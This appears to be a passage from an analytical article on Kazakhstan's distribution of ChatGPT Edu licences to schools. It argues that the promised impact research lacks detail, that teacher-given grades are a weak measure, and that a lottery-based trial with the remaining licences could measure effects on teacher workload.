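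Kazakhstan has been promised research on the rollout's effects, but nobody has announced who will do it, what they will measure or when they will report. Valerie Focke said in a Kazakh government announcement about OpenAI's June visit that the partnership would combine tools and training with "impact assessment". She had earlier told The Astana Times that the research would look at education and longer-term economic outcomes, and that OpenAI was in a position to deliver "net positive learning outcomes". Bilim Group already helps develop methods for using AI in schools, but it would be a poor evaluator because it connects teachers to the product and the sponsor partly owns it.

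Pupils' grades could be an unreliable measure of ChatGPT Edu's effect on learning. They may be easy to collect, since the Ministry of Education is modernizing a national database that will hold schools' electronic journals, El.kz reports. But the teachers who use ChatGPT also give the grades, and some may now start from marks it suggests. If the average rose from 3.9 to 4.1, pupils might have learned more, or ChatGPT might have suggested higher marks than teachers would have given on their own. An external test would avoid this problem.

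No measurement was announced before the first 100,000 licenses went to schools, colleges and kindergartens, so it is too late for a proper trial with those. The second 100,000 could still be used for one if the ministry hasn't distributed them. There are far more staff than licenses, so a lottery among interested teachers would be a fair way to decide who gets them first. The English trial found its 25-minute difference with 259 teachers, so a few hundred in Kazakhstan who recorded their planning time for one term could give a useful answer about workload. Finding an effect on pupils' test results would take many more schools and at least a full year.
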